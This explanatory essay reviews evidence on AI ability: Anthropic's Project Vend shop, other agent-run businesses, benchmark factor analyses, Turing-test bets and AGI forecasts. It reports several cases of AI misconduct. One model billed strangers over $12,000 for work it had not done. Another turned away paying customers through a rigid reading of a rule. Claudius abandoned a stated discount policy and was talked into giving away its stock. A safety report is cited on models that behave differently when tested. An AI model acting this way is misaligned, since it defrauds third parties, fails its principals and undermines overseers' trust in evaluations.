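Running a shop tests a model over weeks, long enough for its mistakes to add up, whereas a support chat is usually over in minutes. Anthropic's *Project Vend* tested whether its language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 could run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, helped set up the trial. The model, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers in Slack, a workplace chat program, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge.

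Claudius did some of this well. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that someone wanted, and it refused to order harmful items. But it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

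Claudius's words and decisions differed most clearly over discounts. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, and one of them pointed out that they made up about 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anyone who read only that conversation would have thought that Claudius understood the problem. In a sense it did, but what it wrote one day had little effect on what it did later that week. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so it depended on notes it had saved. Anthropic named learning and memory as major weaknesses. A short conversation cannot reveal a problem like this because the model can still process everything relevant at once.

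The customers were also unusually difficult. Many worked on AI and tried to make Claudius misbehave, so it might have lost less money in an ordinary shop.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, from December 2025, describes a much more successful business. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, ran the shop and its new branches in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

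Adding a second model as Claudius's boss was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the boss, named Seymour Cash, approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two models exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. They ran on the same underlying model with different instructions, so they tended to miss the same things.

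Claudius remained easy to manipulate. Both models welcomed an employee's proposal to lock in the price of a large quantity of onions for January, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try the system, they talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

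Within months, the shop went from losing money on routine sales to usually making money on them, so field results can go out of date quickly. We can't tell from Project Vend how much of the improvement came from better models, because the tools and instructions changed at the same time and Anthropic's employees had grown tired of asking for discounts.

### How far later models have closed the gap

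Simulations suggest very large improvements since then. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, dealing with late deliveries and suppliers who may try to cheat it. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, nearly twice the $8,018 of Claude Opus 4.6, from earlier that year. These scores are evidence that newer models can pursue a goal through thousands of messages without losing track, which Claudius could not do in early 2025. But the simulation's designers decide how its customers behave, and the medical trial gives reason to doubt that simulated people behave like real ones.

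Real businesses have been harder. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna, which runs on Claude. Five months later, according to an SFGate article quoted by Slashdot, the shop's $100,000 budget was down to $60,000 and its revenue was far below the cost of running the model. The reporter saw no other customers and found little worth buying. A clerk called Luna a "decent manager" but said it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist.

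Luna's memory failed in much the same way as Claudius's. It dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance rules it had written, as Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, the AI manager ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Willison (2026) passes on this story from Andon Labs in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* and notes that such experiments often produce amusing anecdotes. Amusing anecdotes give a poor idea of how often the manager orders sensibly.

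In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had earned anything. One of them, Qwen 3.8, had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices.

In the most recent test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the strongest models available each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that the models had bank accounts, websites and email, and had to work without human help. All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models.

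| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it hardly traded. It spent little on advertising and interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2 made nearly all the sales, mostly of permit reports for builders and printed funeral programmes, but spent more on advertising than it earned. A three-month test might have reversed the ranking, since a business often has to spend money before it makes any.

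Andon Labs concluded that the leading models can't yet run a profitable business by themselves but are getting close. The losses alone are weak evidence that they can't, because most people wouldn't make a profit in the first 77 hours of a new business either. Faisal reports only one comparison with people, which is for advertising. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Andon Labs could get better evidence by giving human entrepreneurs the same $1,000, rules and 77 hours.

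## How closely abilities go together: statistical studies across many tasks

Someone impressed by a chatbot can reasonably answer stories of unprofitable shops and bad medical advice by pointing out that a language model that does well on law questions usually does well at programming and mathematics too, whereas ELIZA could only chat. If abilities rise together like this, success in one area is evidence about the others, and it is sensible to generalise from it.

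Researchers have run hundreds of models on the same tests, so they can measure how closely abilities go together. Scores correlate strongly across these tests, but the tests are exam-like, and a good conversation is a different kind of evidence.

### A general factor in test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single underlying quantity, general intelligence, explained this. Factor analysis is a way of looking for such quantities, and researchers apply it to language models.

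1. They make a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. They rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.
3. They calculate how strongly each pair of columns correlates.
4. They look for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce those correlations.

If there is only one factor, the rescaled score of model $i$ on test $j$ is

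$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the model's general ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on it, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else, including luck. Tests $j$ and $k$ then have a correlation of $\lambda_j\lambda_k$, and general ability explains a share of the variance equal to the average of $\lambda_j^2$. If $\lambda$ were 0.8 for every test, each pair would correlate at 0.64 and general ability would explain 64% of the variance.

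In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors rather than one. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and core language modelling (skill at predicting the next word). The statistical fit was poor because the study covered so few models. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at core language modelling. The training that makes a model easier to talk to may therefore raise one ability and lower another.

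*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) covered far more models and found a dominant general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on mental tests. The choice of tests probably raised this average, since nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams, and none tested spatial ability. The weakest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary maths questions. The models averaged only 31% and 33% on these, and guessing would give about 25%, so luck probably hid much of the connection.

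One large factor also appears in newer studies, including Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
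| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one factor |

The share is lower in a more varied collection of tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts it at about half in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, for benchmarks that include watching videos, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreements between studies partly to changes in which models researchers could test.

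These results support generalising from a model's performance on one task to its performance on others. Epoch AI also found that models' rankings on benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, are almost as closely correlated (median 0.68) as their rankings on benchmarks from the same category (median 0.79). Programs like ELIZA and PARRY lacked this range of abilities, so these correlations don't apply to them.

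But a correlation of 0.73 leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose models' scores on some test have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which was the average in Ilić and Gignac's data. Someone who knows nothing about a model and guesses the average will typically be wrong by about 20 points. If they know its score on another test, the typical error falls to $20\sqrt{1-0.73^2}$, or about 14 points.

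### How much of the correlation comes from progress

Shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Among ten-year-olds, shoe size is a poor guide to vocabulary. The same could be true of language models' abilities. A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at almost everything, so abilities could correlate strongly across all models but only weakly among models from the same year.

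Krakauer tested how much of the correlation between test scores comes from progress over time by removing the effect of release date from each score. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, and every pair of tests remained positively correlated. Progress over time therefore explains some of the correlation but not most of it, at least for these 19 models and five well-known tests.

The correlation should also be weaker among the models people are likely to choose between. Suppose that general ability accounts for 80 of every 100 units of variance in each of two tests and unrelated strengths account for the other 20, so that the tests correlate at 0.8. If the leading models differ only half as much in general ability, the variance from general ability falls to a quarter, from 80 units to 20. That equals the variance from unrelated strengths, so the correlation drops to 0.5. Success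 on one test is therefore good evidence that a leading model is better than an old one, but weaker evidence about how it compares with its current rivals.

Krakauer reports such a fall. On a set of four tests, the general factor explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. He takes this as a sign that models are specialising. However, the later group contained only four models, too few to show much. Leading models were also approaching the maximum score on some tests, which would weaken the correlations even if no model had specialised.

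He also found that, after removing the general factor, the remaining differences between the five tests had an average correlation of −0.24. This is mostly a result of arithmetic, although it looks like specialisation. The general factor here is close to a simple average, and five scores' deviations from their own average must add up to zero, which by itself produces an average correlation of about −0.25. It is more informative that hard maths and hard science questions still went together, as did school arithmetic and short programming exercises.

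### Why each model can still be uneven

Correlations compare models with one another, so two tests can correlate perfectly even if every model does much better on one than the other. If three models score 10%, 20% and 30% on one test and 70%, 80% and 90% on another, the correlation is 1, but each model scores 60 points higher on the second test. The rescaling in step 2 removes that gap before the analysis begins.

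Real models can be just as uneven. GPT-5 led Epoch AI's ranking when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* lists a score of 91% on practice problems for a maths competition, but 66% on the abstract visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 10% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

Epoch AI bases its ranking on a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It resembles the item response theory that Kelly and colleagues used in their trivia experiment. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

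$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot really capture everything a model can do, but it predicts most scores fairly well.

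If every model does badly on a benchmark, the calculation rates the benchmark as difficult, even if most people find it easy. A weakness that all models share therefore doesn't lower any model's index. It doesn't weaken the correlations either, because they depend only on differences between models. This is a serious limitation for someone judging a model from conversation. A colleague who explains a decision well today will usually remember it next week, but Claudius agreed to abolish discounts and was soon offering them again. If the other models of early 2025 had the same trouble with memory, factor analysis would not have revealed it.

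Models also have weaknesses that their rivals don't share. The largest pattern in Epoch AI's data after the general factor separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. They were relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively bad at vision and very hard maths. This pattern was only borderline significant, but Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) later reported that the software advantage had persisted, while the maths shortfall had nearly disappeared in the two newest models it covers.

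### Why abilities rise together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, developers have to work on each ability separately, and all the scores rise because customers want all the abilities.

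Both explanations predict high correlations between today's benchmarks, but they differ on tasks that no developer has worked on. A model's success at coding and law is good evidence that it will also manage an unusual task if the deep explanation is right, but may be poor evidence if the contingent explanation is right. Epoch AI sees Claude's uneven profile as slight support for the contingent explanation, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger support. But the benefits of such data might still spread to other tasks.

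*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the related criticism that the index's benchmarks are not independent of the models. Researchers write new tests with current models in mind, and developers train models with the tests in mind.

The correlations also depend on how people have built models so far. Most developers have tried to improve conversation, coding and knowledge at the same time. Gudibande and colleagues instead trained weak models to imitate ChatGPT. These models became much better at pleasing raters without learning more facts, so anyone who relied on the usual correlation would have overrated them. A company that mainly wants its model to seem human could produce the same result.

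### Win rates and other abilities

None of the factor studies appears to have included a Turing test, so finding a strong general factor doesn't show how closely success in conversation is related to it. Jones and Bergen's results allow a rough check, because Epoch AI has index scores for all four language models they tested. Epoch AI chose an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

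| Machine witness | Length of game | Win rate | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% | 136 |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% | 150 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 56% | 128 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 5 minutes | 38% | 128 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% | 136 |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% | None |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% | 128 |

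GPT-5 and Llama had the same persona, the same time limit and nearly the same win rate, but their other abilities were far apart. On SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning with misleading details, Llama scored 23% (Epoch AI, *Llama 3.1-405B*) and GPT-5 scored 57% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5 Pro*). The gap in coding was probably larger. METR, which tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model is unlikely to finish it. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly twice that length. GPT-5 is 22 points above Llama, which would mean it can handle tasks about 20 times as long, although this is an estimate from the index and not a direct test of Llama.

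The game reveals little about this difference, as likelihood ratios show. Suppose someone knows that a hidden model is either GPT-5 or Llama. If it wins one 15-minute game, the odds that it is GPT-5 rise by a factor of only 1.07 (59.3% divided by 55.6%). If it answers one SimpleBench question correctly, they rise by a factor of about 2.5. About 14 wins in a row would provide as much evidence as that one correct answer.

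The comparison has some weaknesses. Each model played only about 150 games, so GPT-5's true advantage could be as large as 15 percentage points. GPT-5's index also reflects its best settings, whereas it may have done less reasoning before each reply in a live chat. The persona discouraged both models from showing what they knew, which helps explain the result but doesn't make the win rate any more informative.

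GPT-4.5 has the same index in both rows of the table, although one win rate is twice the other. Someone who ranked abilities by win rate would put GPT-4.5 well above GPT-5 if they used the higher rate. If they used the lower one, they could not reliably put it above ELIZA, which would have to guess on every exam question.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called the model the company's "largest and best model for chat yet", but Ho and colleagues estimated its overall capability at 2.09 on their original scale, slightly below the 2.16 of o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 nano* puts GPT-4.5 three points lower on its capability index than the smallest version of GPT-5. The index may undervalue GPT-4.5 somewhat, because many of its benchmarks test maths and coding, and OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4.5 as more general-purpose than the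 company's reasoning models.

Win rates are somewhat related to ability. With the same persona and time limit, GPT-4.5 won more often than Llama, which has a lower index score. But once a machine is fluent enough to compete, further ability in maths or coding seems to do little to raise its win rate. Three models with personas are too few to give a useful estimate of the correlation. Researchers could get a useful estimate by giving the same persona to 30 or more models with a wide range of index scores.

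### The dispute over human-level general intelligence

Researchers who accept roughly the same test results still disagree about whether they show general intelligence. In *Nature* in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current models already have human-level general intelligence, and they counted conversational success among the evidence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones.) In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had defined artificial general intelligence, in Krakauer's summary, as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based the definition on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and memory. They scored models on each ability separately and found that the scores were uneven.

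The general factor cannot settle this dispute, because it describes how models differ from one another, not how good any of them is. Ilić and Gignac point out that researchers have found general factors in dogs and deer. They also leave open whether the factor in language models reflects intelligence or achievement (skills acquired through training).

Much of the disagreement is about how to treat gaps in a model's abilities. Those who side with Chen and colleagues can fairly say that people are uneven too, and nobody denies a brilliant lawyer's general intelligence because she can't do algebra. Hendrycks and colleagues' approach is more useful for deciding whether to give a model a job. Suppose a job requires five abilities. One model succeeds at each of them 80% of the time, and another always succeeds at four and always fails at the fifth. Both average 80%, but if the successes are independent,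 the first model completes the whole job about a third of the time, while the second never does.

When a model talks sensibly about many subjects in conversation, that is some evidence that it has broad knowledge. But it is hardly any evidence that the model has no serious gaps, because neither side in a friendly chat has a reason to look for them.

By late 2026, the evidence of high ability no longer depended on conversation. Epoch AI's page on GPT-5 also gives the best score any model has reached on each benchmark. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, GPT-5 scored 22% and the best score is 100%. The highest score on the capabilities index is 173, which puts the leading model about as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Llama 3.1. A system can score very high in one field without being broadly capable. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go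 in 2016 but could do nothing else. The index, however, combines dozens of benchmarks, so a highly specialised model may score low on it. Someone who inferred from a chat in 2023 that language models would become broadly capable would have been right, but the chat would have been weak evidence for it.

A weakness that the leading models share can also disappear quickly. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 and three of its rivals from the summer of 2025 scored between 5% and 16%. The best score is now 96%.

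Scores also depend on test conditions. Ho and colleagues note that outside sources generally don't give every model the same scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions. When a model had results from several settings, the researchers kept the highest. The highest score is a good guide to what a model can do with suitable support, but it may overstate how well the model will do for someone with an ordinary setup.

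## Forecasts and policy decisions that relied on conversation tests

To predict when AI will match human ability, forecasters need an event that would show it has happened, and many have chosen passing the Turing test. They have usually tried to fix the test's weaknesses first by making it longer, telling the judges to be difficult, or adding other tasks.

### The 2029 bet

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stakes are $20,000, which will go to a charity of the winner's choice (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *By 2029 no computer*).

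Kapor argued that people draw on bodily experience and emotion when they talk, so a machine that had only read about them would eventually be found out. Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing exponentially and scientists to scan the brain in detail and copy its methods. Language models became fluent without any brain scans, so Kurzweil could win the bet for a reason he did not give. The evidence for Kapor's argument is mixed. Questions about human experience were among the least useful for identifying machines in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, but the model posing as a rock climber could not talk convincingly about fear.

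Kurzweil published the rules that April in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). They are much stricter than those of any test described so far.

1. A committee of three appoints three judges and three human witnesses, whom the rules call foils. Kapor and Kurzweil, or people they nominate, fill two of the committee's seats and choose the third member together.
2. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. Anyone may invent a life story.
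3. Each judge says whether each candidate is human or machine. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
4. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to be at least as high as those of two of the foils.

The computer must meet both conditions. It must answer questions for six hours in a single trial, which is far too long to fill with a few rehearsed stories about a job or a childhood.

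The rules are weaker on statistics. They require at least three trials per session but do not specify how many the computer has to pass. If a computer had a 30% chance of fooling each judge, it would fool at least two of the three judges in about 22% of trials, but it would have about a 52% chance of doing so in at least one of three trials. Kurzweil can also call for extra sessions if he raises the money. The second condition makes a lucky pass less likely, and the committee could prevent one by deciding beforehand how to combine the trials.

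Kurzweil has been careful about claiming victory. After the headlines about Eugene Goostman in 2014, he complained of an "era of premature announcements", according to *Kurzweil does not accept victory in…* (2014). The bet runs until the end of 2029, and no computer appears to have met its conditions yet. In October 2025, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor…*). Some of the remaining doubt may be about whether the committee will hold a proper test in time.

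### Metaculus's conditions for general AI

Metaculus combines its users' predictions into a single community forecast. Journalists and researchers often cite two of its questions as forecasts of artificial general intelligence, and each includes a Turing test as one of four conditions. One is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested…* (Anthony, 2020). The other, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, drops the word "weakly" and has harder tasks.

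| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the standard required for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Score 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas | Average 90% on MMLU, the collection of multiple-choice exams |
| Match the top quarter of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages | Solve programming problems like those in job interviews |
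| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after at most 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

To count as weakly general AI, a single system has to meet four conditions, so a program that could only chat would fail. A LessWrong post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four because it was the only adversarial one. In an adversarial test, judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour people and to try to unmask the machine.

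It is also the hardest to settle. The Loebner Prize held its last contest in 2019, and Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI…* (2021), as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. Metaculus's administrators noted in the question on weakly general AI that Loebner judges had asked programs Winograd schemas, and concluded that the condition calls for an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Jones and Bergen's games may not qualify, since most of their judges made small talk. The question on weakly general AI was still open in the second half of 2026.

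Users have raised other problems. A judge can expose an ordinary chatbot by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because it will refuse in a way that few people would. Someone may therefore have to build a system specially for the test, which no company needs to do. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten of the exams in the training data, but outsiders can hardly check whether a system meets it. Some users also suspect that many forecasters ignore the conditions and predict when whatever they call general AI will arrive.

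Because of these problems, the official date could come well after the abilities it is supposed to mark. Neither question has been settled, although the leading models of late 2026 can do a great deal of skilled work. If a policymaker waited for the announcement before acting, the timing would depend partly on when somebody organised a test.

### How the forecasts moved

The forecasts have moved by decades. The figures for 2020, spring 2022 and 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and those for October 2022 come from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023). The latest figures come from Metaculus.

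| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No figure |
| Around spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023, after GPT-4's release | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The forecast for weakly general AI had fallen by about 14 years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT gave millions of people their first good conversation with a machine, but it could not have caused that drop. Forecasters had been reacting to earlier models, some of which they could have known only from published examples and test scores.

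January 2026 passed without an announcement, so the 2023 forecast was too early under the question's rules. That is only weak evidence that forecasters had overrated the models, because an acceptable test is difficult to stage. The forecast for general AI instead moved earlier, from 2033 to 2030, in about a year. Both forecasts are still very uncertain. In the second half of 2026, the middle half of the community's distribution for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

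### Forecasters who expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 169 people made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments.

For one question much like those on Metaculus, superforecasters and experts predicted when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar reports a median answer of 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts.

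In the participants' written reasons, one team cited "the impressive state of the art in language models", and another thought that AI might pass the Turing test within a decade if the recent pace continued. Others objected that a difficult Turing test would expose systems that were still narrow. Some also pointed out that people had been making bold predictions about AI for decades and that several of Kurzweil's had failed.

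By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk…* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
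| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. The four errors are not independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong. The forecasters also expected machines to be capturing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 as they actually were, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all the checked questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

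The Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters every month or so. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research…*. That score is imprecise because the set had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five, but the median expert had expected it to take five years to reach.

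A later survey asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, before the survey closed.

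The panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The median expert gave this a 20% chance by 2030, Reynolds reports in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the median forecast for 2040 as 60%. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whom Reynolds interviewed, forecast 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said early in 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland thought the detailed rules might explain the panel's lower figures. The institute that awards the prize waits at least two years after publication, so even a correct proof takes a long time to count.

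Forecasters have not always been too cautious. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI by 2030, predicted AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their median forecasts for test scores were mostly close. The forecasters expected a best score of 40% on the FrontierMath problems, where the actual best was 40.7%, and 88% on a programming test, where the actual best was 80.9%. But they expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

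### Does impressive conversation inflate forecasts?

On most of the measures here, forecasters expected too little progress, which is evidence against the idea that good conversation led them to expect too much. In the 2026 panel survey, the public expected slower progress than experts and superforecasters did, even though the public probably know AI mainly through chatbots. The public's median forecast for when AI would reliably manage eight-hour software tasks was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

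The records do not rule out this effect. Most of the questions settled so far are about test scores, and conversation could inflate other kinds of forecasts, such as how soon a chatbot will be able to replace a nurse. Being impressed by a conversation could also have raised forecasts that were still too low, which would have made them more accurate, though not for a good reason.

None of these studies reports whether people who had seen more demonstrations made larger errors, so they do not test the claim that demonstrations distort forecasts. The nearest thing to a test came about by chance, because the 2022 tournament ended a month before ChatGPT's release and its organisers surveyed the participants again over the following months. Superforecasters then gave only a 13% chance of general AI by 2070, which does not suggest that their enthusiasm had surged. But the survey defined general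 AI much more strictly than the tournament had, as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, so the answers to the two are not comparable.

Researchers could test the claim by randomly assigning forecasters to watch a polished demonstration, read a table of test results or see neither. They could then ask everyone the same questions about the coming year and compare the groups' errors.

### What officials have been shown

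Governments have better evidence than conversation, but it also has limits. The International AI Safety Report (2026), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts wrote for policymakers, describes an "evaluation gap". Pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. They leave out much of the complexity of real work, and some models can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently. The medical trial is a clear example of the gap, because the models did far better alone than their users did with them. Officials who relied on exam scores instead of conversation would still need to know what happened when people used the system.

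In October 2022 a UK House of Lords committee took evidence from Ai-Da, an art-making robot with a human face. Members had submitted their questions in advance, so its fluent answers did not show that it could hold a conversation. The chair sensibly made clear that the robot was not a witness in its own right and that its creator, Aidan Meller, was responsible for its statements. Saudi Arabia had been less careful in 2017, when it granted citizenship to the robot Sophia.

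A demonstration in the US Senate was much more relevant to the decision at hand. In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. Blumenthal asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. One success was enough to prove his point, because a forger needs only one convincing recording. The demonstration would have been poor evidence for a rule about AI in hospitals or courts.

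### What each mistake costs

An official who overrates AI may let a chatbot decide benefit claims because it explained the rules well in a meeting. Claimants would then suffer from its mistakes, many of which they would not notice. Exaggerating AI's abilities can also lead lawmakers to regulate the wrong danger, for example by passing a law on the legal status of talking robots when the pressing problem is fraud.

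Underrating AI can lead officials to reject a precaution worth buying, even when their estimate of the risk is only a few percentage points too low. Suppose a security measure costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 5%. An official who put the chance at 2.3%, as superforecasters did for the Olympiad result, would turn it down, while one who put it at 8.6%, as the experts did, would buy it.

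Forecasters have already made this kind of error about a serious risk. OpenAI rates the danger that its models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise this rating from "medium" to "high" in 2025, which it did. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help.

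Empty victories in conversation tests can make such warnings easier to dismiss. Participants in the 2022 tournament pointed to past failed predictions as a reason to expect slow progress, and someone who remembers the announcement about Eugene Goostman could easily dismiss the next claim too. Some scepticism is reasonable towards a person or company that has exaggerated before. But Goostman's victory was weak evidence about AI in 2014, and learning how weak it was should not have changed anyone's opinion of later systems.

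## Evaluation designs that support calibrated judgments

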